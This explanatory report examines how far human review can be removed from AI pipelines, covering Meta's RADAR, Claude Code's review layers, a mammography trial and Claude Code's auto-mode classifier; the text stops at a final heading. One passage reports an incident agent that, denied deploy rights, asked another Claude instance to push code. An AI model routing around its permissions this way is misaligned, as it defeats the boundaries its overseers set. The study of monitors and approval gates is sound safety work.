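# Human Review in AI Pipelines: How Much Can Be Removed, and Which Errors Escape

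## How automated checks and human reviewers share the work

In human review, a person examines a case in an automated process and can change or stop the outcome. The case might be an invoice whose figures a model has read from a scan, a card payment with a fraud score, a mammogram, an AI agent's request to write to a database, or a proposed code change. In the simplest arrangement, a person checks every result before it takes effect. Many organisations now let software pass the routine results and show people only the cases that a rule picks out. People disagree about how much human review can be removed, and much of the disagreement is about which errors get through without it.

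A person counts as a reviewer here only if their refusal can stop the outcome. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next.

It makes most sense to remove human reviewers from structured tasks, which have fixed inputs, a limited set of outcomes and a stated standard of correctness. For example, an invoice has known fields, each with a right answer, and the firm can pay, reject or query it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper with no measurements of its own, defines a right answer as the exact text on the page, its location, its value under a declared convention (so that "1.250,00 EUR" becomes one thousand two hundred and fifty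 euros), and an explicit mark where the text is illegible, absent or ambiguous.

Code changes fit the description less well. A change has a definite format and two main outcomes, merge or refuse, but engineers write down only part of what makes it right. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, argues that when an experienced engineer reads a change and fails to understand it, the confusion is a finding about the code. That standard seems hard to put into a test.

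### The path of a case

Meta's system for code changes follows most of the sequence. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which decides whether a change may enter the company's code without a person reading it first. Meta uses the term "diff" for a change awaiting review, which programmers generally call a pull request.

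The sequence starts with AI output, and one of RADAR's main sources is RACER, a tool that follows pre-set instructions to write code changes for chores such as removing dead code or moving to a new framework. About 3,000 of RACER's changes entered the codebase each week at the time of the study.

The automated checks come next. These are any tests, rules, classifiers or AI reviewers that pass or stop a case without a person. For a change from RACER, the system looks up the track record of the instructions that produced it, applies fixed exclusions, compares a risk score with a threshold, and has a language model read the code.

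The routing rule then determines which cases pass automatically and which are escalated, or sent to a person. RADAR's rule is strict and escalates any change that fails even one stage. A routing rule can also escalate some kinds of case regardless of the model's output. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a study of a conversational assistant, reports that identity verification and other safety-sensitive requests always go to people. Lonkar treats the design of the rule as a constraint problem, in which the designer weighs the risk left in the automatic path against the cost of review and cannot send people more cases than they have time for.

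Escalated cases go into a queue for a human reviewer, who can confirm the machine's answer, correct it, or pass the case on for a further decision. Lonkar asks evaluators to count these results separately, including machine errors that the reviewer accepted and correct answers that the reviewer needlessly changed. Recording a case only as "reviewed" would hide both kinds of mistake.

Release is the step at which the code goes live, the payment leaves, or the agent gets its permission. For changes from automated sources, Meta adds a configurable delay at this step so that a human reviewer can still reject what the checks have approved. A delay is more useful when the outcome is harder to undo. Engineers can usually undo a merged code change more easily than a finance department can recover money sent to the wrong supplier.

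Finally, in an audit, people review cases that the checks have already passed. A random audit selects those cases by chance. Meta also relies on the record of past outcomes. A set of RACER instructions can pass automatically only after 60 days with no production incidents and with low rates of reverts and human rejections. That record contains only the faults that somebody noticed, but a random audit can find others.

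### Rules, scores and AI reviewers

Automated checks come in three kinds, and they fail in different ways.

Fixed rules and tests give the same answer every time. An invoice rule might require that the subtotal and tax add up to the total. At Meta, fixed rules exclude open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley law on financial reporting from the automatic path. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate business software, describes a rule that raises the risk level of any operation touching a second brand's records. It reports 100% accuracy for the rule, but this follows almost by definition, because the rule only has to detect the condition its designers wrote into it. The figure doesn't show whether those operations were the harmful ones. A rule can also pass a case for the wrong reason. Lonkar warns that figures may add up by coincidence even when the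 machine has misread the page, and an invoice matched to the wrong supplier will still pass arithmetic checks.

A statistical risk score uses past cases to estimate how likely a new one is to go wrong. Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts which code changes will cause production incidents. Adams and colleagues illustrate its use with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, but misses the other 40%. Someone has to choose the cutoff. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with 20% for most AI sources and 50% for sets of RACER instructions with a good record. These percentages are relative rankings, so they don't show how likely a change in the safest half is to be faulty. A risk score also has the least data to draw on for edge cases, which are rare in the data used to build or test the system and its checks.

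The third kind of check is an AI reviewer that reads the content of the case. Adams and colleagues added one because fixed rules use file names, authors and thresholds, and cannot determine what code does. Meta's AI reviewer sorts each part of a change into safe categories, such as formatting or added tests, and risk categories, such as logic errors or security holes. It accepts the change only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

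AI reviewers are already common. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so readers should treat the exact figure with some caution.

### Three ways to withdraw people

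An organisation can remove human review entirely for some cases. Meta does this for mechanical code transformations that involve no language model. Engineers vet each transformation once, and every change it produces then passes without individual review. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) describes the extreme case, a "software factory" in which no human writes or reviews the code, and guardrails and automation validate it. In the paper's own experiment, Cate sought only an automated check that a pull request must pass before a human reviews it, which would reduce reviewers' workload without reducing their authority.

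Human review can also happen after release. RADAR has two grades of approval for human-written changes, and the lower grade lets the author ship immediately and have a colleague review the change later. The author doesn't have to wait, but the colleague still has to do the review, and any error is live in the meantime. Changes that meet stricter criteria get the higher grade and need no human review before or after release.

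The remaining way to share the work is for people to review only a sample. Before widening the release of the conversational assistant, its developers had 28 annotators judge 1,173 conversations. One development version passed the checks for correctness and for grounding in source material but failed an internal risk gate, and the developers held back the wider release. Reviewing a sample helps developers judge the system as a whole, but it doesn't help customers who received wrong answers in conversations outside the sample.

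### A thousand invoices

In an invented example, a firm processes 1,000 invoices by machine, and the machine misreads 40 of them. Automated checks pass 850 invoices, including 10 of the misread ones. The other 150 go to human reviewers, who catch 24 of the remaining 30 misread invoices.

| Path | Invoices | Wrong | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 850 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Human queue | 150 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
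| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The automation rate is the share of cases completed with no human decision, here 85%. The error rate among the automatic passes is 10 in 850, or about 1.2%. If the firm had picked 850 invoices at random, about 34 would have been wrong, so the checks select correct invoices better than chance.

The same checks look much worse when judged by their miss rate, the share of truly bad cases that a check or reviewer lets through. The automated checks let through 10 of the 40 wrong invoices, a miss rate of 25%. The reviewers let through 6 of the 30 they saw, or 20%. An escaped error is a wrong outcome that gets past every check, automated and human. There are 16 of these, or 40% of the errors the firm started with.

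If people had read all 1,000 invoices and still missed a fifth of the wrong ones, 8 errors would have escaped. On that assumption, the firm's staff read 850 fewer invoices, but 8 more wrong ones escape. Reviewers reading everything might miss more than a fifth, because they would have to stay alert when 96% of the invoices are correct.

The firm can see the 24 corrections in its records, but it can't tell the 10 errors that passed automatically from the 840 correct invoices that did. A random audit of 85 automatic passes would find one of the 10 errors on average, if the auditors missed nothing. Because audits count as human review, the review workload would rise from 150 invoices to 235.

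A pipeline can automate nearly all its decisions and still get many of them wrong. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a test of an AI agent on 60 cases. A routing rule then sent a case to a person if the agent asked for review or disagreed with a separate classifier whose score was clearly high or clearly low. The rule escalated only two cases, for an automation rate of 96.7%. The agent was wrong in both, but it was also wrong in 19 of the 58 cases decided automatically, so the rule missed about 90% of its 21 errors. The researchers devised the rule after inspecting these same 60 cases and present it as exploratory, so this small trial doesn't show how the rule would perform in a working fraud department.

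### Why reviewers are short of time

Code review used to keep pace with code because a senior engineer could read faster than a junior could write, as Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review*. AI agents now write far faster than anyone reads. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared software firms before and after they adopted coding agents. Across the 655 firms in the paper's November update, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, according to Woodruff's (2026) summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a wider gap between writing and releasing code. AI tools led developers to save 180% more code changes but increased the number of software releases by only 30%, a difference they attribute to human bottlenecks.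 At Meta, the amount of code in a typical human-landed change roughly doubled in a year, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

The longer queue's effect on the quality of review is less clear. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which congestion makes reviewers' time scarcer, so they pass more medium-risk drafts without scrutiny. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data seem instead to have reviewed changes more closely. Woodruff reports that active review took 58.5% longer after the agents arrived, and that comments per change rose by 38.6%. Woodruff adds that these firms are probably more disciplined than most, since they all pay for an engineering analytics platform.

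The pressure also exists outside software. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 examples, including insurance claims, chargeback disputes and patent applications. A person has to decide whether each of these is sound.

### The three positions

One position is that automated checks should pass low-risk cases and people should review only the exceptions, so that human attention goes where risk and the need for judgement are greatest. Adams and colleagues justify RADAR this way. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 article whose abstract Allspaw quotes in order to dispute it, goes further and argues that coding agents can serve every stated goal of review more cheaply, so human approval is no longer a necessary part of quality control. A third position is that a person must stay involved in every consequential decision, even if only, as Osmani (2026) puts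 it in *The Code Nobody Reads*, to own the choice to ship a change that nobody has read in full.

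## The case for reviewing only the exceptions

The argument for reviewing only the exceptions starts with the cost of reviewers' time. A review costs the same whether or not it finds an error, and most reviews of routine cases find none. A firm that can estimate how likely each case is to be wrong can assign reviewers to the cases where they would prevent the most damage and let the rest through.

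### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an automatic outcome has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong outcome costs L, and a review costs c. Passing the case automatically carries an expected loss of p × L, so the firm should escalate the case to a person whenever p × L is greater than c, that is, when p is greater than c ÷ L.

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived a general form of this rule for pattern-recognition machines. Chow let the machine "reject" a case, or refuse to answer, and assigned separate penalties to correct answers, errors and refusals. The policy with the lowest average penalty is to refuse whenever the chance of error exceeds a fixed threshold. If correct answers carry no penalty, that threshold is the penalty for a refusal divided by the penalty for an error.

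If a review costs $5 and an error costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.5%, so a person should review any case with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong. The firm breaks even at the threshold because it spends $1,000 on 200 reviews to find one $1,000 error. If an error costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. A person should then review even a case that is 99.9% likely to be right, because passing it without review carries an expected loss of $100 and reviewing it costs $5.

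The simple version assumes the reviewer always finds the error. If reviewers miss 20% of the bad cases, each review removes only 80% of the expected loss, and the threshold for a $1,000 error rises from 0.5% to 0.625%. If they miss 90%, it rises to 5%. Poor reviewing therefore strengthens the case for withdrawing reviewers, but the firm could also respond by improving them.

The $5 figure holds only while reviewers have time to spare. Once the queue is full, reading one case means leaving another unread, so the cost of reviewing a safe case is the damage done by the risky one left unread in its place. This probably explains much of the appeal of reviewing only the exceptions, since AI now writes code much faster than people can review it.

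The rule also needs a probability for each case, but Meta's Diff Risk Score only ranks them. The example setting from Adams and colleagues, which flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, shows how much the missing probabilities matter. Suppose that out of 100,000 changes, 100 would cause an incident (the 100 is an invented figure).

| Group | Changes | Would cause an incident | Chance per change | Expected loss if an incident costs $1,000 | Expected loss if it costs $100,000 |
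|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% | $6 | $600 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% | $0.44 | $44 |

For a firm that pays $5 per review and loses $1,000 per incident, the score separates the changes worth reviewing from the rest almost perfectly. People should read only the flagged tenth, because reading the other 90,000 changes would cost $450,000 and prevent at most $40,000 of damage. If an incident costs $100,000, the firm has no reason to skip any change based on its score. The 40 incidents in the unflagged group would cost $4 million, so reading all 90,000 changes pays for itself if reviewers catch at least five of those incidents.

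### How Meta's RADAR picks its exceptions

Meta applies this reasoning at scale with RADAR. By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into the company's code. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 changes a day.

RADAR first looks at where a change came from. Mechanical transformations that engineers have already vetted skip the later checks. Code written by a language model varies from one change to the next, so each change goes through the checks separately. Changes from RACER, Meta's tool for AI-written chores, face the most conditions. A set of RACER instructions needs a clean 60-day record and a minimum number of past landings to make that record meaningful. It also has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some instructions that have caused incidents. It also blocks those with words such as "test" in their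 names, so that no change to the testing infrastructure goes in without human oversight. RADAR would block a set of instructions with a history of reverts even if another set without that history produced identical code.

For human-written changes, eligibility depends partly on the author. The author must belong to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when the software breaks, and must either have an engineering or data role or have made more than 10 changes in the past year. Interns must wait 60 days.

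RADAR then applies fixed rules. In addition to the exclusions for open-source and financial-reporting code, it screens out human-written changes that are still drafts, that a reviewer has already rejected, that have unacceptable test results, or that contain blocklisted phrases or touch blocklisted files.

The next step is the Diff Risk Score, which Meta first built to find changes safe enough to land during code freezes, when most merging stops. Each organisation within Meta sets its own cutoff, which fits the cost rule, since faults in an internal dashboard and a payments service do different amounts of harm. One organisation has relaxed the cutoff for bot-written changes so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer instead.

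The AI reviewer reads the remaining changes. It checks that each one doesn't alter business logic that needs human judgement. If a change affects how the program behaves, the reviewer assesses whether the new behaviour is correct and the risk is low. Bot-written changes that pass still wait out the delay before landing, and Meta can pause any source that triggers a safety incident.

Meta later relaxed the risk cutoff from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Changes that RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

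### What RADAR's safety record can show

Those ratios are large, and with hundreds of thousands of changes they are very unlikely to be due to chance. But RADAR selected changes that looked safe, and these would have caused fewer incidents than the rest even if a person had read every one. The ratios therefore don't isolate the effect of removing human review.

The risk score alone could account for a good part of the gap. In the worked example above, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even before anyone decides which changes to review. RADAR adds several filters on top of the score, so a fifty-fold difference would not be surprising. Selection would also help explain why the gap is so much wider for incidents than for reverts. Meta trained the score mainly to predict incidents, so it should predict them better than it predicts reverts.

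The comparison is also odd because Adams and colleagues calculate the ratios over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the roughly 203,600 it didn't land. Some of those presumably landed after a person approved them, and others may never have landed, in which case they couldn't cause an incident or need a revert.

Adams and colleagues are open about most of this. They write that the comparison "is not a causal estimate" and call it an operational indicator. They note that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, that engineers sometimes fix a fault without logging an incident, and that their throughput figures don't measure the value of the replaced reviews. They are less cautious about the relaxed cutoff, which they say increased automation "without degrading safety". Readers can't check that claim because the paper gives one pair of ratios for all the changes and doesn't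 separate those made before the cutoff moved from those made after.

A footnote addresses the missing comparison more directly. Domain experts examined all the incidents by hand, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is awkward, but in context it seems to mean that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, this is better evidence for removing human review than the ratios are, because it concerns what review would have added to these particular changes. But people at the company that built the system made this judgement in hindsight, and the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents or the experts' method.

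A defender of RADAR could fairly answer that reviewing only the exceptions requires a low enough rate of escaped errors in the automatic path, even if automated approval is no safer than human approval. Judging whether the rate is low enough requires the absolute figure, and Adams and colleagues report only the ratio between RADAR's incident rate and that of other changes at Meta. If other changes cause incidents once in 1,000, RADAR's cause them once in 50,000, and a $5 review isn't worth buying even if an incident costs $100,000. If other changes cause incidents once in 100, RADAR's cause them once in 5,000, and the same review saves four times its cost, provided the reviewer catches the fault, a condition the footnote bears on.

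The gain in speed is clearer. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that human-reviewed changes took about four times as long. The median time that changes spent in review or waiting for it was 35% lower. Here too, some of the difference must come from RADAR handling the easy changes.

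### The Claude Code team's layers

A team can avoid part of the selection problem by following its whole codebase over time, which keeps the hard changes in the count. The developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, published figures for theirs in the post *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang 2026, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt). Wang reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

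The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. To see whether it is saving people's time, the team tracks the median and 95th percentile of human approvals per pull request, the number of human comments, and how long each change waits for a person. It also tracks the rates of reverts and incidents because, in Wang's words, "if they rise, we haven't saved human time, we've only moved it". This is close to the cost rule, which weighs the work of repairing errors against the work of reviewing changes.

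A change goes through the first layer before anyone opens a pull request. Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter (a tool that looks for suspicious or badly formed code). A second agent then reads the change without the history of the session that produced it.

Once the pull request is open, the required tests run across several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and those that pass are ranked by severity. There is also a separate security review, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. All the reviewers are versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots.

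A classifier then reads the change and assigns it to a tier that needs no human approval, one approval or two. Changes to some paths in the codebase need a person's approval whatever the classifier decides. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the post, lists billing code, the auto-updater and the files that control the automated tests, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These choices make sense under the cost rule, because a faulty auto-updater could leave users with a broken program and no easy way to receive the fix, and a bad change to the test files could weaken a check on every later change. Meta's block on RACER instructions with "test" in their names also protects the tests.

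After approval, a merge queue runs the checks again on the latest version of the code. Most of the remaining protection comes from limiting the damage from mistakes. New features sit behind flags, switches that turn a feature on or off without new code, and Anthropic's employees use the features first. The release then reaches one group of users before the rest, and the author and the on-call engineer watch for trouble. In the cost rule, flags and fast rollback lower L, the cost of an error, so fewer changes justify a reviewer.

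The team has also had to restrain its AI reviewers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that focused mostly on code that predated the change. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score.

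The figures on reverts are encouraging but limited. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted about 20% more changes in total than before. That may be a good trade for twice the output, but users are affected by the number of faults, not the share. The team can also undo a mistake by switching off a flag or making a further change, which may not show up as reverts. And a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of withdrawing people from the effects of everything else that changed over the summer, including the volume and mix of changes.

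Anthropic applies a similar scheme across the company. Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the firm sorts its code by risk and that entire codebases still require strict human approval. People also review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where a person must approve its comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

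Clinton estimates that the present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This supports using the checks, because those bugs got past whatever review existed at the time. But the checks would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs, so on this evidence they are a useful addition to human review but a doubtful replacement for it in the code where incidents do the most harm.

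In one of Clinton's cases, an agent that investigates incidents had permission to read logs and write documents but not to deploy code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate that was still in place stopped the change. Clinton concluded that the boundary should depend on what an agent can reach, including other agents, and not on its instructions.

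Other firms report similar results. Clinton mentions that Intercom, a customer-service software company, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. Anthropic sells the tools involved, so it has an interest in publicising such results. But its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* also reports customers saying that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. If that's common, an organisation may lose very little by no longer having people review routine changes.

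Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced in November a product in which Claude can also approve pull requests if the team's policy allows it. In the policy file, the team sets how many human reviewers each part of the code needs. For example, billing code might need two and test data one. If several rules cover the same change, the strictest one applies. A team can first run the policy in an observation mode, which shows what the outcomes would be without enforcing them.

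Written exceptions are easy to inspect, but a team can still get them wrong. Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Approvals*, warns that the person who wrote a change can count toward the required number of people, so a rule that asks for one person may mean that nobody else looks at the change. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a review, so unless the team also requires one, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

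### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence for concentrating human attention comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which mammograms need both. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual double reading or AI-supported reading. Unlike RADAR's ratios, the trial's comparison is between groups that should have had nearly the same underlying risk, and it covers all the women, including those with suspicious scans.

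In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

Interim results showed a 44% cut in the number of readings. This design could cut readings by at most 50%, if every woman had one reading instead of two, so the trial came fairly close to the maximum.

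The full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*). AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and raised no more false alarms. The miss rate was therefore 19.5% instead of 26.2%, while radiologists did a little over half as many readings.

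To count the misses, the researchers followed the women after screening and recorded interval cancers, those diagnosed between one screening and the next. Some of these were visible on the earlier scan, and others grew later. Interval cancers are the closest thing screening has to a record of escaped errors. A random audit of the negative scans would mostly have radiologists look at the same images again, while an interval cancer is a diagnosis that shows the patient has the disease.

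The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, a difference of 12%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than 20%, and the result met that standard. This is the right kind of test for a decision about withdrawing reviewers, since the saving in readings is already a benefit and the open question is whether patients do worse.

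Most of the rise in the detection rate came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from having fewer interval cancers. With the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a detection rate of 78.4%, close to its actual 80.5%. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 versus 262), but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers wouldn't have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be cases of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

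When the trial took the second reader away from the low-scoring examinations, it also gave every remaining reader the software's score and marks. This help may have made up for errors that the missing reader would have caught. A hospital that copied the routing rule but hid the marks from its radiologists couldn't count on the same result.

MASAI supports moving second readers to the cases that need them most. Its main limit for the wider argument is that a radiologist still read every mammogram, so it didn't test letting the lowest-scoring examinations through with no human reader, the way RADAR does with code.

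## The case for letting an automated check replace human approval

When people review only the exceptions, they still decide the hard cases. Some people go further and argue that an automated check should take over certain decisions completely, because it makes them better than people do now. They compare the check with the reviewer an organisation actually has, who is tired, has other work and approves almost everything. If that reviewer misses eight dangerous actions in ten, a check that misses one is a large improvement, even though a reviewer who missed none would be better.

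*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses two imaginary guards for the same coding agent to illustrate how more human review can give less protection. The first guard sends a person five approval requests, and the person reads each one carefully. The second sends hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is clicking "Approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

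Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write code and run commands on a developer's computer. An agent fixing a bug may try to install a package, delete a directory or send data over the network. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most such actions, shows the developer the command and waits for an answer. The developer can refuse, so this is full human review. But a long session can produce hundreds of prompts, most of them about harmless commands, and people stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue.

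Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of them concerned safe commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work. Developers are evidently willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read, although many rejected plans were probably unwelcome rather than dangerous.

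A permission prompt often gives the reviewer little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

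Many developers have already stopped approving every action themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

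Developers who read their agents' code carefully don't seem to take the same care when approving commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure was 61%. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

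### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an AI classifier that reviews actions in place of the developer. Actions that only read files run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and undo those later. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and anything that reaches the network.

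The check works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. Even at that rate, a session with 100 harmless actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one mistaken block.

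The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because an attacker could hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

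When a code change fails a check, Meta's RADAR sends it to a person. Claude Code's auto mode returns a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds a safer way or asks the developer for approval. According to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation, the developer also gets a notification and can approve the action so that the agent may retry it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts, and auto mode resumes once the developer approves the prompted action. If nobody is available to ask during an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues working.

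Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August and is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under manual approval.

### A test with 1,053 people

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

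The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports that the testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier allowed. Therefore, both stopped 137 commands, the classifier alone stopped 800, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
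| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This table is the best evidence for replacing human approval. If a firm had kept the classifier and also asked a person about every command the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

That improvement would take a lot of staff time. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra dangerous command they stopped. At five seconds a prompt, that is more than 240 hours, or six weeks of a developer's time. It might be worth spending that time to save a production database, but not a folder of temporary files.

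The testers were also more likely to miss commands that the classifier missed. They stopped 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it let through. They caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, but would have caught about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used, so a few harmless-looking ones could account for much of the overlap.

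The result depends on the classifier being able to block commands. If it had only passed suspicious commands to these testers for a decision, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have approved 800 of the 937. A smaller experiment suggests this is a real danger. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of errands. In one group, a model escalated all seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and people then approved 46% of them. Auto mode's fallback has the same weakness, because it asks a person to decide on the kind of action the classifier has been blocking.

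The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits the argument about fatigue, though some of it may arise because the testers who get through 50 prompts are the ones who click fastest. Fatigue also can't account for most of the misses, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. This evidence suggests that fewer prompts alone wouldn't make them good reviewers.

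### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The paid testers had nothing of their own to lose, so their main incentive was to finish. A developer has more reason to read a command that would delete the only copy of a month's work. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Real users' 97% approval rate and their rules that approve commands in advance suggest that developers don't read most prompts closely on their own projects either. To match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, which seems unlikely with prompts in their present form.

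Better prompts might close part of the gap. In another of Yan's groups, people approved or refused each of the assistant's 18 actions and stopped 59.6% of those that went beyond the request. They read plain descriptions of what each action would do instead of shell commands. Problems were also frequent, which makes them easier to spot, with 7 of the 18 actions needing refusal. Yan's actions were milder, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, so the 59.6% isn't directly comparable with the 13.6%, but human reviewers' catch rate clearly isn't fixed.

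Anthropic's account of the study also leaves out false alarms. A useless classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The 0.4% rate from March suggests the real classifier is far from blocking everything, but that figure comes from a different test, on Anthropic employees' own sessions.

The tester study covers only the decision to run or block a single, clearly dangerous command. An approval prompt also gives developers a chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood the job, which the study did not measure. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. The tester study provides even less evidence about fraud decisions or medical images, where the reviewer is a specialist with a different track record.

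Anthropic designed the comparison and has a commercial interest in the result, and there is little outside evidence on how people handle approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) states that no earlier study had looked at how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests as they arise. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier.

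### Harm in real sessions

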